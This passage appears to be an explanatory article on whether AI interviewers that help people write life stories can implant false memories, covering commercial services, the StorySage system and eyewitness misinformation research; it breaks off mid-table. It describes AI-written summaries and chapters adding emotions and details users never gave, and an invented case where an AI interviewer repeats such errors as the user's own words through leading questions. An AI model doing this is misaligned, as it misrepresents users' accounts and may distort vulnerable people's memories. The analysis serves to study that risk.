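# Can AI interviewers that help people write their life stories implant false memories?

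## How AI life-story interviewers work and what a false memory is

An AI life-story interviewer uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to ask a person about their past and help turn the answers into a written life story. Several companies sell this service, often to families who want a printed book of an older relative's stories, and university researchers have built their own systems.

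The concern about memory comes from research on eyewitnesses. Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown in experiments that what people hear or read about an event afterwards, called post-event information, can change what they remember of it. A witness may get this information from a police officer's question or from another witness. Someone who tells their life story to an AI interviewer gets it from the AI's questions, replies, summaries and draft chapters. How far the eyewitness findings apply to AI interviewers is still largely inferred, because no experiment appears to have tracked users' memories over many sessions with one.

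### One memory, from question to chapter

Ruth, an invented user, is a 74-year-old retired nurse whose daughter has bought her a subscription. The system opens by asking about her first hospital job. Ruth talks for a few minutes about starting on a men's surgical ward in October 1973. She says that on her first morning she dropped a tray of glass thermometers, and Sister Doyle, the nurse in charge, "had words" with her about it. In this example, Sister Doyle actually took Ruth into the office and spoke quietly. Ruth no longer remembers that part, and in real life there would probably be nobody left who could tell her.

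The system reacts. It replies that this must have been humiliating, and asks whether the other nurses saw. Ruth says she supposes they did.

When the conversation ends, the system gives her a session summary, which restates what she said. According to the summary, she dropped a tray of thermometers on her first day and Sister Doyle shouted at her in front of the other nurses. The summary turns "had words" into shouting and presents as fact something Ruth had only supposed. The draft chapter, written in the first person, adds that she can still hear Sister Doyle's voice ringing down the ward. Ruth can edit the chapter, but she enjoys it and corrects only the name of the hospital.

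The system has also stored notes on the date, the ward, the people and the shouting. Two weeks later, it begins the next session by reminding Ruth that Sister Doyle shouted at her in front of the others, and asks whether this affected how she treated her own students. Ruth has now come across the shouting in a summary, a chapter and a question, each time presented as something she had said.

### What the services on sale do

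Few products take a customer through every step of that cycle, and the differences matter for memory. On some, people still choose most of the questions. Remento, an American company, launched in October 2023 and sends storytellers a weekly email or text with a question or photograph that their family picked in advance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A Mark Cuban-backed AI startup is helping families turn conversations with their…*, Fortune). Remento also selects some prompts itself, and says that these become more personal as the service learns about the storyteller. Storyworth, founded in 2013, also uses regular questions. With Iloomi, a smaller app, the storyteller picks a memory and the AI then asks the questions.

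Software starts to act as an interviewer when it asks follow-up questions. In early 2026, Storyworth introduced *Magic Interviews*, phone calls in which an automated interviewer asks follow-up questions "to help bring out details". Kindred Tales, a rival of Remento, has a chatbot named Ali that bases its follow-ups on what the user has just said. Nick Hern, a co-founder, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that just over half of customers chose the AI version before 2025 and that 80% have done so since. At Remento, people ask the follow-up questions. According to the company, relatives receive the finished story and can then ask a follow-up through the website. If Ruth had used Remento this way, she would not have heard an automated interviewer describe her morning as humiliating, though she might still have read prose written by software.

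All four services can turn speech into prose, though most of them also offer something closer to a transcript. Remento's *From recording to written story* lists three settings. A cleaned transcript keeps the storyteller's words and drops the "ums", a first-person story restructures the recording as if the storyteller had written it, and a third-person story reads as if a biographer had written it. The cleaned transcript would keep Ruth's "had words", but either of the other settings might change it. Storyworth offers a similar choice through two products. Its Story Calls go into the memoir word for word, according to Storyworth, while a Magic Interview becomes a written narrative. Kindred Tales' software does light editing and will write a first draft for customers who want one.

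Customers of Remento and Storyworth can edit the text, and both companies link the printed book to the original recordings through QR codes. The recordings safeguard the written account because anyone who doubts a sentence can listen to what was said, but they protect Ruth's memory only if she listens to them herself.

Iloomi makes the largest promises. Its App Store listing advertises a biographer that "remembers everything you share" across every story and draws out memories users did not know they still had, such as the song on the radio or the sound of a screen door. Users can also have a story rewritten with one tap to add humour or detail, because the company considers stories "living documents, not frozen ones". Iloomi does not explain where the extra detail would come from. Eyewitness research gives reason to be cautious about these claims. A detail that surfaces after fifty years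 may be a real memory that needed the right cue, but it may equally be a plausible guess made because a friendly interviewer asked for one, and neither the user nor the software can tell which without outside evidence.

Relatives are another source of post-event information. On Remento, anyone involved in a project can contribute prompts or upload photographs to base prompts on. Storyworth's *Family Calls* lets a friend or relative join the storyteller on the phone to ask questions and share memories, and the company saves a cleaned-up transcript. Iloomi invites family and friends to add their own perspectives to a shared story. Much of this will help, because old photographs are good cues and a sister may well remember what Ruth has forgotten. But Ruth's daughter might upload a picture of nurses on a hospital lawn and label it "Mum's first ward" when it shows the second hospital Ruth worked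 in. Ruth may then trust the wrong label because it comes with a photograph and from her family.

### Inside a research system: StorySage

Unlike these descriptions, *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) explains in full how the software turns an answer into a chapter, using a system the team built at Stanford University. The system divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

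The Interviewer talks with the user, drawing its questions from an agenda prepared before the session. It asks more about a topic when the user answers at length, and changes the subject when the answers are short or the user skips a question. It can also search a "memory bank" of what the user said before. In the paper's example, a user called Nick mentions that his mother introduced him to his first instrument. The Interviewer searches the bank, finds an earlier note that the instrument was a piano, and replies, "I remember you mentioned that your first instrument was a piano". It then asks who taught him.

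The Session Scribe fills that bank during the conversation. It breaks each answer into separate memories, labels them with the date, place, people and emotional context, and links each one to the user's original words. It also proposes follow-up questions, and compares each new question with the three most similar ones already answered to avoid repetition.

Two more agents do the writing. The Planner groups the new memories and assigns each group a place in the book, and a checking loop reruns it if any stored memory lacks a place. The Section Writer then writes the text from the Planner's instructions and the user's own wording. After each session, the user reads the draft and can edit it or leave comments for the system to act on. The Session Coordinator, the last of the five agents, prepares the next agenda from topics the user has selected, unanswered questions and suggestions from the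 other agents.

Passing the user's own wording to the Section Writer is a sensible precaution, because the writer then doesn't have to rely on the notes alone. It would at least have Ruth's phrase "had words". The label for emotional context is riskier. Ruth named no emotion, but a system that has to fill in that label may infer one. The Interviewer can then repeat an error from the notes after "I remember", which makes it sound like something the user once said.

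Before they finished the design, Talaei and colleagues showed a prototype to 20 adults, who noticed invented content in their autobiographies and felt that the writing lacked their own voice. The team therefore made accuracy one of its design goals and measured it in two ways.

In a simulation, language models played the parts of four real people from their Wikipedia biographies and sat through ten sessions of 20 questions each. Another language model then split the resulting autobiographies into single claims and judged which of them had support in what the "user" had said:

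accuracy = (supported claims ÷ all claims) × 100

With GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the team later used with real people, StorySage scored 99.3%, against 98.6% for a simpler comparison system. At that score, roughly one in 140 of StorySage's claims was unsupported. The true rate could be higher, because the judge is told to compare the text with "source memories". If those are the Scribe's notes, a mistake in them would count as supported.

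The user study involved 28 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork. Fourteen used StorySage, and the other fourteen used a comparison system first and then StorySage. The comparison system was modeled on GuideLLM, an earlier autobiography interviewer. It worked through a fixed list of life-story questions and kept a summary of earlier sessions. With each system, participants did two 15-minute interviews, read the draft after each one, and then answered 13 questions on a seven-point scale.

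People liked StorySage better. In each group's ratings of the system it used first, StorySage's median was one point higher for overall experience and two points higher for control over the interview's direction, and both differences were statistically significant. Its autobiographies averaged 1,064 words, compared with 557 for the other system, and covered about 33 memories, compared with 14. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported noticing text that did not reflect what they had shared.

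Talaei and colleagues conclude that neither system introduced inaccurate memories into the autobiographies. They also report that the text sometimes contained adjectives and emotions that users had never expressed, which they attribute to GPT-4o's training and its tendency to frame things positively. One participant who tried both systems preferred the simpler one and complained that StorySage presented information less accurately.

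This is weak evidence either way about false memories. The study counted text as accurate if it matched what people had said within the previous hour. The team did not test what participants remembered of their own lives, before or after, and participants could not report changes they didn't notice. The paper also gives too little weight to the added emotions. In Ruth's story, the difference between "had words" and "shouted" is mostly one of tone, but it changes what happened.

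### Remembering as reconstruction

A text can alter a memory because people rebuild an event each time they recall it, using the traces it left, their general knowledge and whatever the present situation supplies. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, made the classic case for this in *Remembering* (1932), and later psychologists have largely kept his conclusion. He had people read an unfamiliar folk tale and retell it at intervals, and found that they dropped what made no sense to them and changed the rest to fit what they already knew. Ruth puts the morning together from a fragment (the tray, the broken glass, the sister's displeasure) and decades of knowledge about wards and ward sisters. The result is usually good enough, and often right. A detail from a chapter will become part of the memory in the same way if it fits.

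Whether it stays there depends on source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from: experience, imagination, another person or a text. Memories carry no reliable label of origin. Marcia Johnson and other psychologists who developed the idea argue that people infer the origin from the qualities of the memory. Real experiences tend to bring back more sight, sound and feeling than imagined ones, so a vivid detail feels like something that happened. This is a good guide, but it sometimes fails. If Ruth reads about a voice ringing down the ward and pictures the scene, her mental image will include sound and feeling, and a year later she may not recall that it came from a page.

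Life-story software seems well suited to producing that mistake because it writes vividly, in the first person, about events so old that the person's original memories are faint. This is an inference from how source monitoring works, and the StorySage study provides no evidence for or against it.

### The three-stage experiment

Most of what psychologists know about post-event information comes from one experimental design with three stages. Participants first witness an event, usually in a film or a series of slides, so that the experimenter knows exactly what happened. Some of them then receive misleading information about it, perhaps in a question or a written account, while a control group gets the same material without the misleading part. Finally, everyone takes a memory test.

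Suppose the film shows a nurse pushing a blue trolley. Afterwards, 100 people answer a question that mentions "the white trolley", and a control group of 100 answers one that mentions only "the trolley". On the test, 45 people in the misled group and 20 in the control group say the trolley was white. (These numbers are invented.) The control rate is 20%, the share of people who report the false detail without any suggestion, because they guessed or weren't paying attention. The suggestion therefore accounts for 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points. Without a control group, a researcher would attribute all 45 to it. The misinformation effect is this loss of accuracy after people receive false information about an event they have seen.

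The design alone doesn't show why those extra 25 people answered as they did. Some may never have noticed the colour and picked it up from the question. Others may remember blue but assume that the experimenter knows better. Still others may now picture a white trolley when they think back. All of them give the same answer on a simple test, so many researchers also ask participants how they know the detail or where they came across it.

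An AI life-story interview meets none of these conditions. There is no film of Ruth's first morning to check her memory against, and no way to see what she would have remembered if the chapter she read had left out the shouting.

### Wrong texts, false reports, false beliefs and false memories

Talk of "implanting false memories" can run together four different outcomes, which call for different evidence.

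| Outcome | What it is | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text | A summary, chapter or stored note departs from what the person said or from what happened | The chapter has Sister Doyle shouting |
| False report | The person gives the wrong detail when someone asks | Ruth tells her grandson that the sister shouted |
| False belief | The person is convinced it happened but has no experience of remembering it | Ruth is sure of the shouting because it is in her book, though she cannot picture it |
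| False memory | The person has the experience of remembering it | Ruth hears the voice and sees the other nurses turn round |

Ruth's book can contain a wrong sentence without her having a false memory. She may strike the sentence out, or leave it in because it makes a better story and still remember the morning exactly as before. The accuracy figures for StorySage cover only wrong texts, not anything further down the table. Wrong texts still matter, because Ruth's grandchildren will inherit the book whatever happens to her memory.

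Of the other three, false reports are the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret. Ruth might repeat the detail about the shouting to be polite, because she read it last week, or because she remembers it. To tell belief from memory, a researcher has to ask what she sees and hears when she thinks back, and whether she would still say it happened if the book did not exist. The answers are subjective, and someone who at first only believes an event happened may picture it so often that they come to feel they remember it.

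A false memory can be a false detail or a whole implanted event. The shouting would be a false detail, a wrong element in the memory of something that did happen, since Ruth really did drop the thermometers. An implanted event is an episode that never took place. Ruth would have one if the system asked her about the night a fire broke out on her ward, when there had been no fire, and after some weeks of such questions she came to remember the smoke and the rush to move the beds. An event is much harder to implant, because a false detail only slightly changes a scene Ruth already remembers, whereas she would have to build the scene of the fire from nothing and then take it for part of her life.

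## What leading questions do to memory

A leading question suggests its own answer or assumes a detail that hasn't been established. The question that opened Ruth's second session was leading because it assumed that Sister Doyle had shouted. Courts restrict such questions because they influence the answer. In the 1970s Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, asked whether leading questions also influence what a witness remembers afterwards. Her experiments started the research on the misinformation effect, and psychologists argued for years about how to interpret the results.

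### "Smashed" and "hit"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students answered a list of questions, one of which asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students read the verb "hit", and the others each read one of four alternatives. Estimates averaged 40.8 miles an hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

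The students were poor judges of speed. Some of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds, and the students estimated a 20 mph collision at 37.7 mph and a 40 mph collision at 36.1 mph. The verb therefore affected their estimates more than the cars' actual speed did. But a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph may have taken the verb as a hint, without any change in their memory of the crash.

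To test whether the wording of a question could change memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film with a four-second pile-up. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question, and fifty no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the control group. The "smashed" group's error rate was therefore 20 percentage points above the control group's 12%, though about two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

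The higher speed estimates did not fully explain why more students who read "smashed" reported broken glass. Among students who had guessed between 6 and 10 mph, 27% of those who read "smashed" reported glass, compared with 9% of those who read "hit". These percentages rest on small numbers, because the fifty students in each group were spread over four speed ranges. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn later merge over time into one memory, and that people can no longer tell which part came from where.

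The "smashed" question contained nothing false, since the cars did crash. But the verb made the crash sound worse, and the students supplied the broken glass from what they knew about bad crashes. An AI interviewer that tells Ruth her first morning "must have been humiliating" may have a similar effect. The remark contains no invented fact, but Ruth may add a raised voice and an audience because humiliating reprimands usually involve them.

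### Questions that take something for granted

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, then tested questions that contained a false detail. She showed 150 students a video of a car accident and asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. The other half got the same question with no mention of a barn. The video had no barn. A week later, 13 people in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 in the second (2.7%).

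The barn in that question is a presupposition, something that has to be true for the question to make sense. The student is concentrating on the car's speed and, to estimate it, may picture the car on that stretch of road, now with a barn in the scene. Loftus borrowed an idea from the study of language, that listeners assume they already know about whatever a sentence presupposes and attach the new information to that memory. If they have no memory of a barn, they may add one. When somebody asks about a barn a week later, they remember the one they pictured and mistake it for one they saw.

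Presuppositions are also awkward to reject. Someone who answers "no" to "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" has still accepted that there was a bus. To reject it, they would have to object to the question, which people seldom do in conversation because they assume that speakers have good reason for what they presuppose. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) single out presuppositions that might be true and that the listener has no independent way to check. The listener is likely to treat these as fact, and most questions about a morning in 1973 would contain presuppositions of this kind.

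It was possible that the mere mention of a barn had done the damage. In her last experiment Loftus therefore compared two ways of bringing up the same object. Her 150 participants watched a film, shot from inside a car, in which the car hits a baby carriage pushed by a man. Fifty then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another fifty answered questions that presupposed those things, and the last fifty answered neither kind. A week later everyone got the direct questions, and these percentages said yes:

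| Not in the film | No earlier question | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Asking directly whether an object was there was much safer than asking a question that presupposed it. The difference between the direct group and the control group was not statistically significant, but the direct group falsely remembered each of the five objects more often, so even a neutral question about something that never existed may carry a small risk.

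A quarter of the control group reported the woman with the carriage without any prompting, presumably because in 1975 they expected a woman to be pushing a baby. The presupposing question raised that to more than half. When a suggestion matches a stereotype, many people already report the detail without it. The hospital sister who shouts at a clumsy new nurse is also a stereotype, so Ruth might have been inclined to remember her that way even if no software had mentioned it.

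Leading questions changed people's memory of numbers as well as objects. Forty students watched eight demonstrators break up a class, then answered a question about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, those asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. Only a tenth of each group gave the exact number in their question. Without those people, the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50, so most of the difference came from people whose answers had shifted towards the suggested number without matching it.

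A true presupposition brings out more correct answers. When a car in another film really had run a stop sign, 53% of students whose earlier question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. But some of the additional students may have been reporting the sign from the question, just as others reported the barn, and their answers would have sounded the same if there had been no sign. The higher percentage therefore doesn't necessarily support having interviewers supply helpful details.

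### The stop sign and the yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested whether a question could replace a detail people had seen, not just add a new one. They showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was "stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they thought they had seen.

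Among participants whose question named the right sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong sign. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The famous 34-point gap overstates the harm, because the other group's question named the right sign, which helped them. A follow-up with 90 students included a fairer comparison, a group whose question mentioned only "the intersection". In that group 19 of 30 chose correctly, against 13 of 30 in the group whose question named the wrong sign. The misleading question therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

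Loftus and colleagues also tested whether the students had knowingly gone along with the questionnaire to be agreeable. After the follow-up experiment, they explained its purpose and asked the students which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had named. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only two now said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is evidence against deliberate agreement, but it is weaker than it might seem, because giving that answer also required a student to remember the questionnaire and go back on a choice made minutes before.

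The team also checked whether many students had never noticed the sign, in which case the question would have filled a gap in their memory. They asked 90 other people to add whatever they remembered to a sketch of the junction, and 45% put in the correct sign. More than half did when the sketch included a car waiting at the junction, which drew attention to that corner. Many people therefore had a memory of the sign that the question could interfere with. Loftus and colleagues said they could not tell whether the new sign had replaced the old one in memory or was competing with it.

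### Does the memory itself change?

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that these experiments gave no proof of harm to the original memory. Their own slides showed a repairman stealing from an office and using his toolbox to hide what he took. If the slides showed him with a hammer and a later written account mentioned a screwdriver, people had to choose between the two on the test.

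Take 100 people who read no misleading account, and say that 40 of them remember the hammer. (These numbers are invented.) The other 60 guess, and half of them guess right:

40 + 30 = 70 correct

Now take 100 people who did read about the screwdriver, and assume that it did nothing to their memory of the slides. Again 40 remember the hammer. Of the 60 who don't, perhaps 30 recall the screwdriver from the account and choose it in good faith, while 30 guess:

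40 + 0 + 15 = 55 correct

The misled group does 15 points worse even though nobody has lost a memory. The gap grows if some people remember the hammer but trust the written account more than their own memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza modified the test so that people chose between the hammer and a new object, such as a wrench. Nobody had read about a wrench, so people who didn't remember the hammer would guess equally well in both groups. If the account had damaged memories of the hammer, misled people should still have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

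Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied in *The Fate of Memory* (1985) that the modified test might be too insensitive to detect real damage. Later work gave this some support. In a 1989 experiment that timed people's answers, misled people were as accurate as the others on the modified test but slower, which points to some interference. On the ordinary test, they chose the false object as quickly and confidently as they chose things they had really seen. If they had been weighing up two conflicting memories, they would have taken longer. Tversky and Tuchin, in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony* (1989), replaced the forced choice with yes-or-no questions about the objects and also found that misleading information interfered with memory of the original.

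Loftus and Hoffman (1989) instead replied that even if the memory of the hammer survives intact, a person who sincerely comes to remember a screwdriver has gained a memory of something that did not happen, which matters in its own right.

In 1990, Stephen Lindsay tested whether people report suggested details only because they defer to the misleading account. *Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory* (Gamble, 1999) reports that Lindsay told people before the test that the account contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Anyone who remembered reading about the screwdriver therefore had a reason to leave it out. For some participants, he made the slides and the account easy to confuse by presenting them one after the other in similar circumstances and giving the test two days later. These people still reported suggested details as things they had seen. When the account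 came two days after the slides, in a noticeably different setting and just before the test, people could mostly tell the two apart.

This fits the idea of source monitoring, and it is a problem for interviews about the past. When Ruth recalls the ward and the AI adds a detail, both happen within the same minute, in the same conversation and on the same subject, so she may later mistake the AI's detail for her own memory.

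Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, again tested whether misinformation damages the original memory. They showed 72 students the office theft, gave them an account that was wrong about two of four objects, and then warned them that it contained errors. They asked the students to write down everything they remembered from either source, so a student could report both the hammer and the screwdriver. The students recalled 36.8% of the true objects that the account had contradicted and 47.2% of those it had not. In 9% of the responses that gave a suggested object, students wrote it down twice, which meant that they remembered both seeing it and reading about it.

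Belli and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain the gap in their main experiment by running the same procedure with 36 people who never saw the four objects. These people guessed right more often when the account had not misled them (7.8% against 2.8%), so guessing could explain some of the gap. But when the researchers dropped the objects that were too easy to guess or that hardly anyone recalled, the guessing rates evened out and the gap in the main experiment remained (36.5% correct when misled, 49.0% when not). They also reviewed results from McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test. Several experiments using it had found memory damage when the object was conspicuous and the test came three to seven days later, but those with background objects and delays under half an hour had generally found none.

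McCloskey and Zaragoza were right that the early percentages mix guesses, deference and real errors of memory. Later experiments show that people do mistake suggestions for things they saw, and that a suggestion can make the true detail harder to recall. Nobody has shown that a suggestion erases the original memory, and perhaps nobody can, since a memory that seems lost might return with a better cue.

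### What makes a suggestion more likely to stick

Misleading questions distort memory more when they are asked after a delay. Loftus and colleagues tested 648 students on the Datsun slides at intervals of up to a week. Some answered the misleading question straight after the slides, and others just before the test. When the test came at least 20 minutes after the slides, 46% of the first group and 31.5% of the second chose the right sign. The second group was also more confident when wrong than when right.

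The usual explanation is that people resist a false detail when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, which is harder when the memory has faded. Loftus and Banaji call this discrepancy detection in *Memory Modification and the Role of the Media*. They describe an experiment in which people saw slides of a purse snatching and then read an account of it on a screen, one sentence at a time. The account contained errors, such as changing a woman's red hair to black. Readers who resisted the errors spent an average of 10.1 seconds on each sentence, while those who accepted them spent 7.6 seconds. People told to read slowly also noticed more of the errors, so the difference wasn't only due to some readers being naturally more careful. Ruth may therefore catch more errors in her chapter if she checks it line by line than if she reads it for pleasure.

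In an exception to the rule about delay, James Dooling and Robert Christiaansen found in 1977 that misleading information did more harm when it came early. Their false information was the name of a famous person, about whom participants already knew a great deal. Loftus and colleagues could not explain why this knowledge would reverse the effect of delay. The exception may apply to life stories, because people also know a great deal about themselves.

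Background details are easier to change than central ones, mainly because people remember them less well. Gamble points out that researchers who used the office theft mostly asked about details like the brand of a coffee jar or soft drink, which a real witness would have no reason to notice and a detective no reason to ask about. When she had students recall a minor crime from slides, a 48-hour delay reduced their recall of background details but made no significant difference to their recall of central ones. She measured forgetting and did not try to mislead the students. By this reasoning, Ruth's memory of dropping the tray is fairly safe, but leading questions could change her memory of who else was in the room.

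People also consider the source of a suggestion. Dodd and Bradshaw found that participants rejected false details about a car accident when the details came from the driver's lawyer, but accepted them when no source was named. An AI interviewer has no obvious stake in whether Sister Doyle shouted, so it is unlikely to make users as wary. But it was not on the ward in 1973, and users who keep that in mind have a good reason to trust their own memories over its suggestions.

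### Who is easier to mislead

Young children, especially before school age, are more suggestible than adults. Adults with a smaller working memory (the capacity to keep several things in mind and work with them at once) are easier to mislead than other adults. In one experiment, people with vivid mental imagery were also easier to mislead, perhaps because they pictured the false detail so well.

Older adults are the important group for life-story services. Some experiments have found older people more suggestible than younger ones, some have found no difference, and a few have found older people less suggestible on certain kinds of question. A 2014 meta-analysis by Lindsey Wylie and colleagues found that older adults were more easily misled on average. Some of the difference seems to reflect declines in mental capacity that often come with age but do not affect everyone equally, so a sharp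 80-year-old may be harder to mislead than a distracted student.

The average also needs care because these experiments give older people false information about a film that is new to them. Older people tend to take in fewer details of the film, and they also tend to be worse at keeping track of where a detail came from. Only the second weakness clearly applies to Ruth. She was in her early twenties when she dropped the thermometers, so she formed her memory of that morning when she was young, but she is 74 now and has to separate what she remembers from what she reads about it. Comparing how age groups remember a new film can't show how far the first fact offsets the second.

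### From a filmed accident to one's own past

The wording of a question affects what people say about their own lives. Before her film experiments, Loftus interviewed 40 people who believed they were taking part in market research on headache products. Those asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked the same question with the word "occasionally" reported 0.7. But these were immediate answers about a current habit, and Loftus did not check whether the wording changed what anyone remembered later.

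Two student projects that Loftus and Banaji describe come closer to ordinary life. In the first, a woman left her bag on a bench in a railway station, and a man reached into it and pretended to hide something under his coat. When she came back, she cried out that her tape recorder was gone, though there had never been one. A week later, a caller posing as an insurance agent asked the bystanders whether they had seen the recorder. About half said yes, and some described its colour or its case. The project had no control group, so we don't know how many bystanders would have said yes without her outburst.

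The second project involved an older memory and a written text, as a life story does. In a review for a campus newspaper, a student mentioned a scene from a film released several years earlier and deliberately described its black limousine as white. Half of the people he found who had seen the film and read his review remembered a white limousine, while those who had not read it mostly remembered a black one. However, he found very few people who had done both, and the colour of a car in a film is not important to anyone's life.

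The other studies in this section tested people's memory of films and slides they had seen at most a week earlier. This includes the 2024 experiment with an AI interviewer, which used a short film of a robbery. All of these studies altered memories of details in something people had witnessed, and none was designed to implant a memory of a whole event.

If the rule about faded memories extends to fifty years, a gap that long could make suggestions more powerful. Students who saw the Datsun slides but read nothing about the sign were, after two days, only guessing which sign they had seen. Ruth's memory of the other nurses' expressions is probably even weaker. But few memories last half a century. Ruth has completely forgotten most of her mornings on the ward, and she remembers this one because it mattered to her. She also took part in it and had strong feelings at the time. The students had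 no such reasons to remember a stranger's Datsun, so the percentages from those experiments may be too high for the central events of a life story, though they are more plausible for its background details.

Participants in an experiment also assume that the person asking the questions knows what was in the film, whereas Ruth knows that only she was present for the events she is describing. That ought to make her more willing to object, at least until the system presents a detail as something she said herself.

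Earlier retellings could help or hurt. If Ruth has told the story at family dinners for decades, she knows her version almost by heart and will probably notice when a question contradicts it. But that version may already contain errors, and knowing it well does not help with the parts she always leaves out. If she never mentions the other nurses, a question that places them at the door does not contradict her usual version.

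## How AI interviewers word their questions

Leading questions can change what people remember, so it matters how often AI interviewers ask them. Researchers who build these systems often instruct the language model to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. Several teams have checked how well the models follow such instructions, mostly by sorting the questions the models ask into types like those in guidelines for interviewing witnesses.

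### Types of question

*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the question types that matter when interviewing child witnesses. The table shows four of these types as questions to Ruth, when she has said only that she dropped the tray and that Sister Doyle "had words" with her.

| Type | Question to Ruth | What it puts into the conversation |
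|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me about your first morning on the ward." | The topic |
| Directive question | "Where were you when Sister Doyle had words with you?" | A request for one detail of something Ruth has mentioned |
| Closed question | "Did the other nurses see?" | The other nurses, and a choice between yes and no |
| Leading question | "How did you feel when Sister Doyle shouted at you in front of the others?" | Shouting and an audience, both as established facts |

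The system asked Ruth the closed question in her first session. She had not mentioned the other nurses, and without the question she would probably never have assumed that they saw. Closed questions invite guesses because "yes" is an easier answer than "I can't remember". But Ruth could have said no to this question more easily than to the leading one.

You can't reliably tell a question's type from its first word. The leading question in the table starts with "how" and Ruth could answer it at length, but it contains two details she never gave. A cued invitation also contains a detail, but one the person has already mentioned: "You said Sister Doyle had words with you. Tell me more about that."

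Guidelines favour open invitations because people are more accurate when they tell a story in their own way. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, the comparison group, who did not stammer, gave an average of 46.7 correct details and 3.4 wrong ones in free recall, an accuracy of 93%. Follow-up questions raised the totals to 75.6 and 10.9, so only about 80% of the added details were correct. Accuracy fell partly because people telling a story freely leave out details they are unsure of, and interviewers then ask about them.

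### The cognitive interview

An interviewer who avoids leading questions still needs a way to help people remember. The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in 1984 as an alternative to ordinary police questioning. It gives witnesses techniques for remembering without suggesting what they should recall. The witness first recalls the scene, such as the light and the furniture, and their mood at the time, then reports everything, even details that seem trivial. They may also tell the story in a different order or describe what another person there would have seen. A later version added advice on building trust, leaving pauses and not interrupting.

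*The cognitive interview*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that cognitive interviews produced many more correct details than control interviews (d = 0.87) and slightly more incorrect ones (d = 0.28). Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The proportion of correct details was almost the same in both kinds of interview.

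An interview can produce more errors even if the proportion of correct details stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary interview gets 40 details from a witness, 34 of them right, and a cognitive interview gets 60, 51 of them right. Both accounts are 85% accurate, but the longer one contains nine errors instead of six. A detective will usually accept the three extra errors, because the police get more details to follow up and can check some of them, but in Ruth's case the errors would simply end up in her book.

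Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, when they gave people two cognitive interviews about a film, two or seven days apart. People recalled more in the second interview and made more errors, with little or no loss of accuracy. Outside the laboratory, Miami robbery detectives trained in the technique obtained 46% more statements from witnesses, with over 90% accuracy, according to Simply Psychology's *Cognitive Interview Technique*.

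Some parts of the cognitive interview suit a life story better than others. In *Drawing to Remember*, an experiment on older witnesses, those who sketched the scene as they thought back to it recalled about 31 correct details, compared with about 25 for those who only thought back to it and about 22 for those who did neither. Those who sketched also invented fewer details. An AI interviewer could ask Ruth to draw the ward and talk through her drawing, so that she supplied her own cues. Asking what another nurse would have seen is riskier, because Ruth would have to imagine the scene and might later mistake what she imagined for a memory. The laboratory trials tested memory for recent events, so they can't show how many of the extra details would be right after fifty years.

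### Can a language model lead less than a person?

There are good reasons to think AI interviewers could avoid leading questions better than people do. Human interviewers get tired, lose track of their instructions and form theories about what happened, which they then try to confirm. Ruth's daughter, for example, has heard about the thermometers before and may ask about the version she knows. A language model doesn't get tired and has no family version to confirm. Its developers can also give it the instructions again before every question and read every question it asks.

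The child-interview study by Sun and colleagues is the strongest evidence for this view. In 2023, each of 78 children aged six to eight watched a video, at most 90 seconds long, of a man and a child talking and taking photographs. The man touched the child to help with the camera, and an interviewer could misread this touching as a sign of abuse. Immediately after the video, 38 of the children answered questions from untrained university students who had not seen it. The other 40 answered questions written by ChatGPT-3.5, with an assistant on a video call typing in each answer and reading out the model's next question. The students and the model received almost identical instructions to ask open questions, one at a time, with a warning that leading questions produce inaccurate answers.

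| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 10.8 | 23.0 |
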